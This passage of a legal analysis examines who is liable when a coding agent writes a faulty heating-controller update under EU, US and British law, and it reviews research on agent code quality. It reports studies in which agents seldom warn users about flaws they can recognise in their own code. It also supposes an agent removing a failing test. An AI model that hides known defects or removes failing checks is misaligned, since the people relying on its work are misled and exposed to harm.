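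The bill also gave claimants no access to evidence held by third parties. Wagner thinks it would have been natural to include product safety authorities, which receive manufacturers' reports of problems, but he doubts that the Directive allows this. Recital 43 suggests that it does, because it lists third parties among the matters the Directive does not regulate. If the agent vendor holds the only copy of the session log, the homeowner could sue the vendor as well, which would make it a defendant under Article 9. That claim would also have to be plausible, and the homeowner might have to pay the vendor's costs if it failed.

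The shops in the heating case are worse off. They cannot claim under the Directive, and Wagner points out that the new German disclosure right apparently does not apply to ordinary negligence claims. He calls it absurd that a claimant can demand evidence in a competition case but not after a severe injury in a road accident.

### How the five presumptions work

In *Sanofi Pasteur*, the Court of Justice barred national parliaments and courts from treating causation as automatically proved whenever certain facts are present, because this would undermine the claimant's burden of proof. EU legislators have now introduced their own presumptions, which judges must apply once the conditions are met. The defendant can always rebut them under Article 10(5), which doesn't specify how strong the rebuttal must be.

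#### Withheld evidence

If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9(1) requires, the court presumes that the product is defective, but not that the defect caused the damage. The software maker can argue that the presumption does not arise because it never had the evidence, or it can use other evidence to prove that the controller was safe.

CMS expects judges to have trouble telling a claimant who has no proof from a defendant who is hiding it. An invoice or an entry in the code's change history may show that a coding-agent session took place, but not that anyone kept the session's log. If the software maker deleted the log before the lawsuit, it no longer has the log at its disposal, and the Directive does not say whether the presumption still applies.

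CMS also worries that manufacturers will avoid the presumption by disclosing so much material that claimants are overwhelmed. It expects legislators to reply that courts can require the evidence in an understandable form. That reply is only partly convincing, because a judge must still notice when important evidence is missing from a well-organised file.

#### Breach of a safety rule

The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The Cyber Resilience Act may contain such requirements. A breach of a rule about recyclable packaging would not create this presumption in a claim over burst pipes.

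The software maker can deny the breach or argue that the controller was safe despite it. The second argument works only if the Court of Justice resolves the contradiction Wagner found between Articles 7 and 10 in favour of Article 10. If Article 7 prevails, a product without the legally required safety is defective, and there is no presumption for the maker to rebut.

According to recital 46, this presumption also covers a product that lacks the means to log its own operation where the law requires such logging. A controller's operating log might contain temperature readings, sensor time-outs and remote commands. A session log records how the agent wrote the code, so recital 46 does not cover a missing one, even if any careful developer would have kept it.

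#### Obvious malfunction

A court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The example in recital 46 is an exploding glass bottle. A cold radiator is a less clear case, because the cause could be a power cut, a broken boiler or an owner who turned the heating off. The homeowner would have a stronger claim if the app had displayed 21 degrees all night while ice formed in the kitchen. The software maker could respond with evidence of another cause or of a use it could not have foreseen.

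#### Typical damage

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under Recital 47, the court judges what is typical mainly from similar cases. Frozen pipes and hypothermia are typical results of heating that stays off in winter. Whether a fall on an icy kitchen floor is typical is more debatable. The software maker can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the pipe burst the day before the controller installed the update.

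#### Excessive difficulty

The last presumption can cover the defect, the causal link or both. It applies if the claimant shows that what they are trying to prove is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Under recital 48, the claimant must argue that these difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them. The software maker can contest the difficulties and the likelihood, or prove that the product was safe.

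The claimant still has to show a likely defect or a likely cause, which is the legislators' answer in recital 48 to the objection that the presumption reverses the burden of proof. How much the presumption helps will depend on each country's standard of proof. It makes a claimant's task much easier in a court that normally requires a high degree of probability. In Ireland, where civil claimants generally need to show only that their account is more probable than not, it may change little unless the Court of Justice decides that "likely" means something less.

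### Whether the claimant needs to know about the agent

Article 10 does not require the homeowner to know who or what wrote the code. The homeowner can allege that the controller left the heating off after a sensor failed. The defect stays the same even if it emerges during the trial that an agent wrote the update.

An agent's involvement does not by itself make a case excessively difficult to prove. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and the "inner workings of an AI system" as examples of complexity, but the controller's sensor routine is ordinary code that an expert can read and test. The homeowners would have a stronger argument for excessive difficulty if they sued the agent's vendor and claimed that the agent itself was defective. Proof might also be excessively difficult if agent-written software were so large and badly explained that no expert could analyse it at a reasonable cost.

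The development history matters when testing fails to reproduce the fault, as can happen with errors that appear only after a rare sequence of events. The session log may show which files the agent changed or which failing test it removed. If the log includes a warning from the agent that the controller might keep using an old reading, the software maker can hardly argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the fault. In a claim against the vendor, the log would help to show whether the software maker's instructions caused the defect.

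However, if an expert can reproduce the fault in an afternoon, the software maker could reasonably object that the session log is unnecessary. The homeowner would then have to explain what evidence the log could provide beyond the code and the test results.

### The sensor fault in court

Suppose a homeowner sues in early 2029. She submits a plumber's report and a screenshot of her heating app showing exactly 20.5 degrees throughout three freezing nights. This evidence should make her claim plausible. She asks for both versions of the sensor code, the test results and her controller's operating log, which the software maker has stored on its servers.

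If the software maker complies, her expert can install the update on an identical controller, warm the sensor and then unplug it. The controller keeps using the warm reading and leaves the heating off. This proves the defect directly, so she needs only the presumption that the defect caused her pipes to burst.

The software maker's best chance of rebuttal is the controller's operating log. If the log shows that the sensor responded all week and the controller kept signalling the boiler to heat, the boiler probably failed. If it shows that the sensor stopped responding on the first night and the controller never signalled for heat again, the software maker has few arguments left.

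If the software maker refuses to disclose the code, the court presumes the defect. The maker could try to rebut that presumption with its own test, but a judge would probably give little weight to a test of code that the homeowner's expert could not examine.

### The open remote interface in court

In the second version of the case, the expert can quickly show that the controller accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. It is harder to prove that an intruder used this weakness in a particular home. The software maker may suggest that the homeowner or someone in her family turned the heating off.

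She could rely on a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act to prove the defect. The software maker would argue that rules on access protect data and networks, not water pipes. This argument looks weak for a device that controls a building's heating, especially since Article 7 expressly mentions "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". If the law required the controller to log remote commands and it had no means of doing so, recital 46 would also support a presumption of defect.

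Neither presumption proves that there was an intruder. The presumption about typical damage may not help, because there may be few cases of strangers turning off heating through an open interface. The claimant could instead argue that the missing records make causation excessively difficult to prove, and then show that an intrusion was likely. If 300 homes lost their heating within the same hour, one intruder is a far more likely explanation than 300 owners turning it off by coincidence.

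The software maker could still defeat her individual claim with server records showing that the command came from her own phone or that her controller was offline that night.

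## Bringing a product liability claim in the United States or Britain

The EU Directive defines software as a product. In the United States, judges decide case by case whether software is a product, because product liability there is mainly state law that courts developed around bottles, cars and machines. Britain's main statute, from 1987, does not mention software. Suppose the software maker had sold the same heating controllers in an American state or in Britain, and the same update had caused the same losses.

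### Whether software is a product or a service

In the United States, strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) covers defective products but not services. A person harmed by a service has to prove negligence. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that judges were wary of holding doctors, accountants and architects strictly liable for professional work. To decide whether something was a product, courts often looked for a tangible object, which software is not. For decades they treated software as a service and mostly applied the terms the user had accepted, according to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

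*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known departure from that approach. A mother sued in federal court in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed.

Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words and images as products, but a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the claim was that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway made the same distinction in the mother's complaint. Part of it concerned what the chatbot's characters had written about sex and suicide. The rest concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and the human mannerisms programmed into the characters. She held that the app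 was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Because she was ruling on the pleadings, she assumed that the mother's allegations were true. According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, the case settled before an appeal court could review the ruling.

Later rulings conflict on whether an app is a product, most visibly in lawsuits over the gambling app DraftKings. In 2025 an Illinois federal judge said the app's interface could be a product (Bloomberg Law, *DraftKings, FanDuel Cases Push Bounds of Design Defect Case Law*). In February 2026 he refused to send the question to an appeal court (Bott, *DraftKings Denied 7th Circ. Appeal In Sports Betting Ad Suit*, 2026). A month later a Pennsylvania federal judge dismissed a similar case because he found that the app, its loyalty programme and other promotions did not make up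 a single product (Times Observer, *DraftKings has no duty to protect addicts, court rules*, 2026). That reasoning leaves room for a claim about the app alone. Still, the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc describes the same gambling app as a product in one state but not in another (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026).

Some claims have failed for reasons that have little to do with the nature of software. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a New York appeal court dismissed claims against social media companies under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. A software maker that ships its own code could hardly use that defence. In California, a court has grouped lawsuits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The title of a procedural order is weak evidence of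 how a judge will rule, though McWaters and Stubblefield take this one as a sign that courts are becoming more receptive to such claims.

#### From chatbots to heating controllers

The heating controller is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is, because it is a physical device and the claim does not concern ideas it expressed. The legal treatise that Florida's courts follow lists a water heater among its examples of products.

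The software maker could argue that the update was a separate service, but this would probably fail because the sensor routine does the job of a mechanical thermostat. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, observe that courts now ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional component or safety mechanism.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposes a more general test in an article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). An item is like a product if a court can judge its safety without examining how reasonably the provider behaved, and if the item can pass from person to person through commerce. The controller easily passes this test, since an expert can unplug the sensor and watch what happens. Geistfeld would also treat a statement of existing fact as like a product,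 because it is either true or false. This could cover an app that displays 20.5 degrees in a freezing kitchen, which a court following *Garcia* might dismiss as mere information.

It is less certain whether business systems count as products. An accounting program that thousands of firms download resembles a product, but a payroll system that a contractor builds for one client never enters general commerce, so it looks more like a service, even if a coding agent wrote all of it.

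Winning this argument at the end of a case may not help a defendant much. Ulmer and his co-authors point out that by then the defendant may have had to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments.

### Which kind of defect a wrong line of code is

American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like a hairline crack in one glass bottle. A design defect is an unreasonable danger in the design, which every unit built to that design shares. A failure to warn is the lack of an adequate warning about a risk that users would not notice. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, so it applies even if the factory was careful. Sharkey writes that most courts apply tests resembling negligence to the other two.

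The homeowner would therefore want to argue that the sensor fault is a manufacturing defect. A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same request can produce sound code on one run and faulty code on the next. The software maker intended its controllers to keep buildings from freezing, but one run produced code that doesn't. On this view, the generation error is like the crack in the bottle, because the intended design was sound and the error occurred in production.

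The software maker would reply that a crack affects one bottle, whereas every controller received the same code, so an expert who compared the failed controller with its neighbours would find no difference. It would argue that the code became the design once the engineer approved the update.

This reply is good but not conclusive. A batch of medicine made with the wrong preservative has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the formula, even though all the vials are identical. The software equivalent of a formula would be a written requirement, for example that the controller must switch to frost protection after five minutes without a sensor reading. Code that did not meet this requirement would depart from the intended design. If the engineer had only asked the agent to stop the controller from crashing when a sensor fails, a court would have nothing definite to compare the code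 with.

The manufacturing argument is also too broad. It would turn most human programming errors into manufacturing defects as well, and it would expose a business with detailed requirements to strict liability more often than a business with none. Courts will probably treat most faults in agent-written code as design defects, except perhaps where the code plainly contradicts a written specification.

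The homeowner may not have to prove which kind of defect the software had. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding treatise from 1998, lets a court infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. A heating controller's failure to turn on the heating in a freezing house could qualify, if she can rule out causes such as a power cut or a broken boiler.

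### Proving a design defect

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test suits the heating case better than a hidden flaw in a database, because people know roughly what a thermostat is for. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to products about which everyday experience gives people definite expectations of safety.

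For design defects, most states use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Suppose a fallback for failed sensors would have cost 5,000 euros to write and test, and that without it, a 3.3 million euro loss had a one in a hundred chance of occurring, by a sensible estimate before release. The fallback would have prevented an expected loss of 33,000 euros, more than six times its cost, so leaving it out was unreasonable even before counting the injuries.

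The claimant normally has to prove that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), she has to show only that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The *Restatement* also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, a feasible change that would have reduced the danger without sacrificing too much of the product's usefulness. Sharkey calls this test especially demanding and notes that few states have adopted it in full. The test is easy to meet for the sensor fault, because the controller could discard a reading after five minutes, hold the building at 8 degrees and alert the owner. The alternative design for the open remote interface is to require a login.

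The alternative design has to be a different controller. A claimant who argues that an engineer should have spent an hour on the review is describing a better way of working, which matters in negligence but doesn't establish how the device should have behaved.

The corrected update would show exactly how the device should have behaved, but in federal courts the claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove a defect. She can use it to prove that a safer design was feasible if the software maker disputes that.

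A warning would not protect the software maker from liability if the maker could reasonably have fixed the design instead, but failing to warn could give the homeowner an additional claim. Sharkey explains that, under the *Restatement*, a seller also has a duty to warn after sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk. If complaints arrived on the first freezing night and the software maker waited three days to alert other owners, those whose pipes were damaged on the third night could also sue over the delay.

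### The economic loss rule

Courts never get as far as applying these tests to most failures of business software. The economic loss rule, which bars most negligence claims for pure economic loss, also applies to American product liability and excludes the cost of the defective product itself. The leading federal case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines on four oil tankers broke down and damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued for repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims, reasoning that when a product merely fails to work, the buyer has not received what it bargained for, and that businesses can deal with this risk in their contracts. The Court also feared that manufacturers would otherwise owe money to an unlimited number of people.

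Software failures typically cause downtime, wrong invoices and lost sales. None of these is physical damage, so the claimant needs a contract claim or an exception such as fraud. Lost data might be different if a court regarded it as the claimant's property, but American courts have disagreed with one another about whether it is, mostly in insurance disputes.

In the heating case, the rule blocks the service firm's claim for lost trade, but in most states it does not block the shops' claims for ruined stock. The stock is property other than the defective controller, and American law, unlike the EU Directive, does not generally exclude business property. All 3.3 million euros of priced losses could therefore be recoverable, compared with at most 2.4 million in the EU. Michigan is one exception. Its Supreme Court held in *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992) that a business that bought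 a defective product for commercial use had to rely on sales law, even for damage to its other property. A Michigan shop that had bought its own controller would probably have no product liability claim.

Homeowners can face a similar problem if the controller came with the house. In *Casa Clara v. Charley Toppino* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court decided that the product bought by purchasers of finished homes was the whole house, so damage to the house from its defective concrete was not damage to "other property". California's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Jimenez v. Superior Court* (2002), which concerned defective windows.

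The economic loss rule does not bar claims for physical injury, so the two people who needed hospital treatment can claim. Someone who was only frightened and miserable in a cold flat may get nothing. *DraftKings Defeats NY Products Liability Suit Over Betting Ads* (Kim, 2025) reports that a New York federal judge, in another DraftKings case, held that product liability does not cover mental distress without physical injury.

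### Suing the agent vendor

Under the component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective.

*Garcia* is a rare case applying this doctrine to AI. The mother also sued Google, which argued that none of its proprietary parts were in Character.AI. Conway held that merely publishing technology that another company later imitated would not make Google a component supplier. But the complaint also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and had provided the computing infrastructure it needed, and Conway found these allegations sufficient at the pleading stage.

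The comparison with an agent vendor is imperfect because Character.AI's language model generated the conversations while the boy was using the app, whereas the heating controller runs only the code that the vendor's model wrote, not the model itself. The homeowner must persuade the court that this code is the vendor's component. Geistfeld's test would help her, because an expert can judge the code's safety without knowing anything about the vendor's conduct. The vendor would answer, as in the EU, that its customer directed and approved the work, and would add that only the customer could test the code on a real controller. A vendor that sells an ordinary subscription on the same terms to thousands of developers is also much less involved than Google allegedly was. The homeowner's case would be stronger if the vendor's engineers had adapted the agent to this controller.

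Sharkey is more optimistic about claims against suppliers. She relies partly on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She infers that an AI developer might likewise have a duty to warn, or to build in safeguards, once it learns that others are using its product dangerously. However, *DeVries* was a maritime case. The duty also arose only where the equipment required the dangerous part, and a coding agent does not require anyone to ship code that ignores a dead sensor.

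The homeowner could instead claim that the agent was a defective tool. She would then have to identify a safer design, such as one that, before declaring a task finished, tests what happens when each input fails, and show that it would probably have prevented this fault. Because an agent's output varies from run to run, one bad result is weak evidence about its design. Duffourc proposes a new category for products that "behave" in this way, which she calls risk management defects. The idea fits coding agents better than the controller, whose code does the same thing every time. But if the court had to examine how the vendor managed risk, the claim would be much like a negligence claim.

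### Why British law is uncertain about software

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The claimant needs no contract with the producer, which Oxford Law Blogs (2019) described as an advantage in connection with AI. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components, and its definition of goods does not mention software.

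A device containing software is clearly a product, but software supplied by itself may not be. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a dispute about a faulty program for calculating local taxes, an appeal judge suggested that a program on a disk is part of the goods sold, but that the same program without a disk is not goods. His remarks concerned sales law and weren't binding, and no later ruling has settled the question under the 1987 Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the Act as applying to physical products.

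In Britain, even the owner of a physical controller could lose, because the producer can argue, as under the EU's old directive, that the defect arose after sale. Britain has no equivalent of the new EU rule that removes this defence for updates. The homeowner could again reply that the update was itself a product, but this works only if downloaded software counts as goods. She could also argue that the device was defective from the start because it had no independent frost protection that would keep working after a bad update.

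If she overcomes this defence, the rest of her claim is simpler than it would be in America. The Act has a single test of defect, whether the product's safety is "such as persons generally are entitled to expect", so it matters less whether the defect is one of manufacturing or design. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, the High Court treated a product's risks and benefits as potentially relevant to that test. The Act covers injury, as well as damage to private property if that damage exceeds £275.

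| Loss in the heating case | American product liability | Consumer Protection Act 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes in 300 homes | Yes, with possible difficulty where the controller came with the house | Only if the later-defect defence fails |
| Stock of 20 shops | Yes in most states | No, business property |
| Hospital treatment of two people | Yes | Only if the later-defect defence fails |
| Lost trade of the service firm | No | No |

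The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals in *Product liability* would bring software and AI systems within the definition of a product, however the producer delivers them, and would allow compensation for lost or corrupted data. They would also create a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The existing defences would stay but be adapted for digital products, which could close the gap over updates.

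The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law, so controllers sold in January 2028 would almost certainly fall under the present Act. The British government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). That could eventually matter for the open remote interface, but the government has not said whether it wants to give victims a right to sue.

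## Judging whether the software maker was negligent

The twenty shops in the heating case cannot recover their 900,000 euros of lost stock under the EU Directive. Unless they bought their controllers from the software maker and can rely on a contract, their best claim is in negligence, for which they must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

The rules below come from English and American courts. German courts ask broadly similar questions under section 823 of the Civil Code, but they make the claim easier to prove. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a farmer whose hens died after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine. It held that once a claimant proves a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove it was not at fault.

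### Duty

The software maker could hardly deny that it owed a duty of care. Since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) in New York and *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) in Britain, manufacturers have had to take care not to injure people with whom they have no contract. A business that sends software to heating controllers can foresee that a defect could let buildings freeze, so it owes a duty to homeowners and shops, whether an engineer or an agent wrote the code. The economic loss rule bars the service firm's claim.

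The agent vendor has a better argument that it owed no duty, because it may not know that a customer is using the agent on heating controllers and can expect the customer to test the result. A court would find a duty more readily if the vendor advertised its agent for safety-related devices.

### What a careful software maker would do

A court compares the software maker with a reasonable business doing the same work. No court is known to have applied this standard to agent-written code, so a judge would ask which of the precautions available in December 2028 a careful maker of heating controllers would have taken.

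| Precaution | Would it have caught the sensor fault? | Would it have caught the open remote interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent's permissions | No, the agent stayed within its task | Only if they kept the agent out of the login code |
| Automated tests | Yes, if one simulates a silent sensor | Yes, if one sends a command without logging in |
| Security scan | Probably not | Possibly |
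| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer asks what happens after a time-out | Probably |
| Staged release | Yes, in freezing weather | Probably not, until someone attacks |

Limits on permissions matter most when an agent can run commands on a live system, as in the PocketOS incident. For the heating update, the most useful precaution would have been to test what happens when a sensor stops sending readings. A judge would find it hard to excuse a heating company that never tried this, since it could have done so by unplugging a sensor. Someone has to make sure that the tests the agent runs cover the dangerous failures.

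In a staged release, the software maker first sends the update to a small share of its devices. Suppose 30,000 controllers are due to receive an update that would cause 1% of them to fail in a freezing week. If the software maker starts with 300 that week, it can expect about three failures and has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It could then stop the release with about three flooded homes instead of 300. The same trial in June would miss the defect because nobody needs the heating. Staging also delays repairs, so there is good reason to skip it when an update fixes a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

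### Industry custom, published standards and the firm's own rules

Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care requires. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings. The owner argued that it had followed usual practice, since most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

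Code review has long been customary. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 75% of GitHub projects required peer review for every contribution and over 90% had automated builds and tests. In practice, review is looser for code written by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects and found no review for 61% of them.

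That figure exaggerates the difference between agents and people. In projects that received pull requests from both, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' went without review. The bigger difference was in who reviewed them. Of the reviewed pull requests, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans' had only human reviewers. A software maker could cite these numbers to show that plenty of developers release agent-written code that no person has examined. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a common practice can still be negligent, and open-source projects are a poor comparison for a company that sells heating controllers.

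Press reports of a senior sign-off rule at Amazon are weak evidence of a stricter custom, because the company denies having the rule. The reports rely on an internal email, described in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), in which a senior vice president reportedly wanted the rule for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon also says that none of the outages behind the reports involved AI-written code, and that in the only one involving an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The shops' lawyers would do better to cite Amazon's mandatory peer review for production access, though they would need similar rules from several companies to show a custom.

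If the software maker broke its own review rule, the shops could use the breach as evidence of negligence, but the breach alone would not prove it. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule does not prove negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise, a business could reduce its legal risk by having no internal rules.

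Published standards work in a similar way. The best-known American one is the Secure Software Development Framework, from the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under version 1.1, from 2022, organisations should decide whether people, tools or both will examine their code, and should test the finished program where needed. The framework is voluntary for most businesses and does not require a person to read every change. A software maker that used automated analysis could rely on the framework, provided that it chose this method deliberately and did not just stop reviewing. Because the framework is about security, it is more relevant to the open remote interface than to the sensor fault.

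#### Whether programmers are professionals

Custom has more weight in claims against professionals such as doctors. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a professional who follows a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts is not negligent. *Bolitho* (1997) added an exception for practices that do not withstand logical analysis.

American courts have mostly refused to recognise "computer malpractice", starting with *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979). Programmers, unlike doctors, need no licence. One exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), where a federal appeal court held an accounting firm's computer consultants to a professional standard. English courts more readily hold anyone who claims a specialist skill to the standard of a competent specialist. An English software maker might therefore call experts to testify that responsible developers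 approve small agent-written changes after a quick look. The judge could still find it illogical to approve such a change without testing the sensor.

### How often agent-written code is faulty

The shops would also argue that the software maker should have known how often agents make mistakes. The research gives no single error rate, and some findings favour the agents.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects and recorded which later changes replaced them and why. Corrections replaced agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than humans' lines, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). The overall replacement rate, which also counts changes made to add features or tidy up, did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the code counted as human probably came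 from AI tools that left no trace, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected recordings of developers' sessions with coding agents and ran a security scanner on the resulting code. The scanner found nearly four times as many new security problems per line in code written almost entirely by agents as in code written entirely by humans. The rate for code that agents and developers wrote together was only slightly above the human rate. The developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may be unusual, and they may have given agents different tasks from the ones they kept for themselves.

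By contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious security patterns less often in agents' pull requests than in humans'. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed varied a lot by product. It was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, another coding agent, compared with 11.5% for humans. The study covered agents from 2025 or earlier, and its search for text patterns could not confirm that a weakness was real.

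| Study | Sample | Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | 182 projects, May 2025 to May 2026 | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions in 2026 | New security findings per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Kraishan | 8,933 analysed pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Pull requests with a suspicious security pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |

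Security companies report larger gaps. Nolan cites research by one of them, Apiiro, in which developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as others. A court should treat such figures cautiously, because these companies sell products meant to fix the problem.

Insecure code already in a project can lead an agent to write more of it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent agents on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. The share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower with insecure examples, depending on the agent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Adding a general reminder about security raised that agent's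 scores to 100% with secure examples and 68% with insecure ones. No human programmers took part, so it is unknown whether people would have copied the insecure examples less often.

#### What the software maker could foresee

Given these results, a software maker can foresee that an agent will sometimes deliver faulty code that looks finished, and that the risk rises if the existing code contains similar faults. The shops would not have to show that it could foresee this particular sensor fault, because courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Their case would be stronger if the software maker knew that older routines in its controllers also kept using outdated readings. However, Sun and colleagues tested memory errors, so an expert would have to explain why agents would copy a sensor error too.

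The software maker could cite Kraishan to argue that agents are no worse than people. That argument would not excuse an untested update, because careful businesses also test the code that people write.

### Whether a second look catches the fault

A software maker can have a second agent review the first one's work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 old pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers had later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewing agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the code was merged. Agents scored up to 25.5 percentage points lower on a large company's private code, partly because more of its bugs could not be understood from the changed lines alone. Private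 code for heating controllers could well present the same difficulty.

Other tests give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of known defects, and the researchers advise against letting agents alone decide whether to merge code. Two of the review set-ups they tested could not run code or use other tools, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that useful comments are a poor sign of a thorough review. By the benchmark's measure, developers would have found 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

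Agents are especially weak at reviewing instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three reviewing agents raised at most 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised about such files. If the software maker's instruction file told the coding agent to keep the last reading whenever data is missing, a second agent reviewing the file would probably not object.

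There is less evidence on how many faults people catch. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' study, and the other half were found after merging, but the researchers chose that split, so it does not measure human skill. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people reading a list of changes are bad at finding deep logical errors and cannot keep up with the volume. AI assistance may not solve this, since Kamalı and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers with AI help found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. On the other hand, Xia and Miller found that agent-written code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review, by about 6% for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed changes. Projects that skip review may have other bad habits too, so this does not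 prove that review made the difference.

The cheapest check may be to ask the agent that wrote the code whether it contains any bugs. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents this about their own insecure code, the agents identified the relevant flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without being asked, the best of the five agents warned the user in only 11.8% of cases, and three never did. A software maker that never asks would struggle to justify the omission. The finding also matters for a claim against the agent vendor, which could have built the question into its product.

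### Weighing the cost of review against the risk

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A business is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. For a precaution that reduces the risk without removing it, the relevant probability is the reduction:

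*B* < (*P* before − *P* after) × *L*

Suppose a proper review of the heating update would have cost 2,000 euros and reduced the chance of this failure from 0.5% to 0.2%. The property at stake was worth 3.3 million euros, so the review would have saved 9,900 euros on average (0.3% of 3.3 million). That is almost five times its cost, so skipping it was careless. Counting the injuries would strengthen the case against the software maker.

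The result holds even if the review misses most failures. A 2,000-euro review pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points, by catching about one in eight failures. A reviewing agent that catches a third of them would save 5,500 euros on average and might cost only a few euros to run.

The software maker might then argue that a human reviewer adds too little once an agent has reviewed the code. The remaining risk after the agent's review is about 0.33%. If a person catches 60% of the remaining failures, the human review saves another 6,600 euros, which is more than its cost of 2,000 euros. The person must catch at least 18% of the remaining failures for the review to be worthwhile, and might not if they tend to miss the same faults as the agent.

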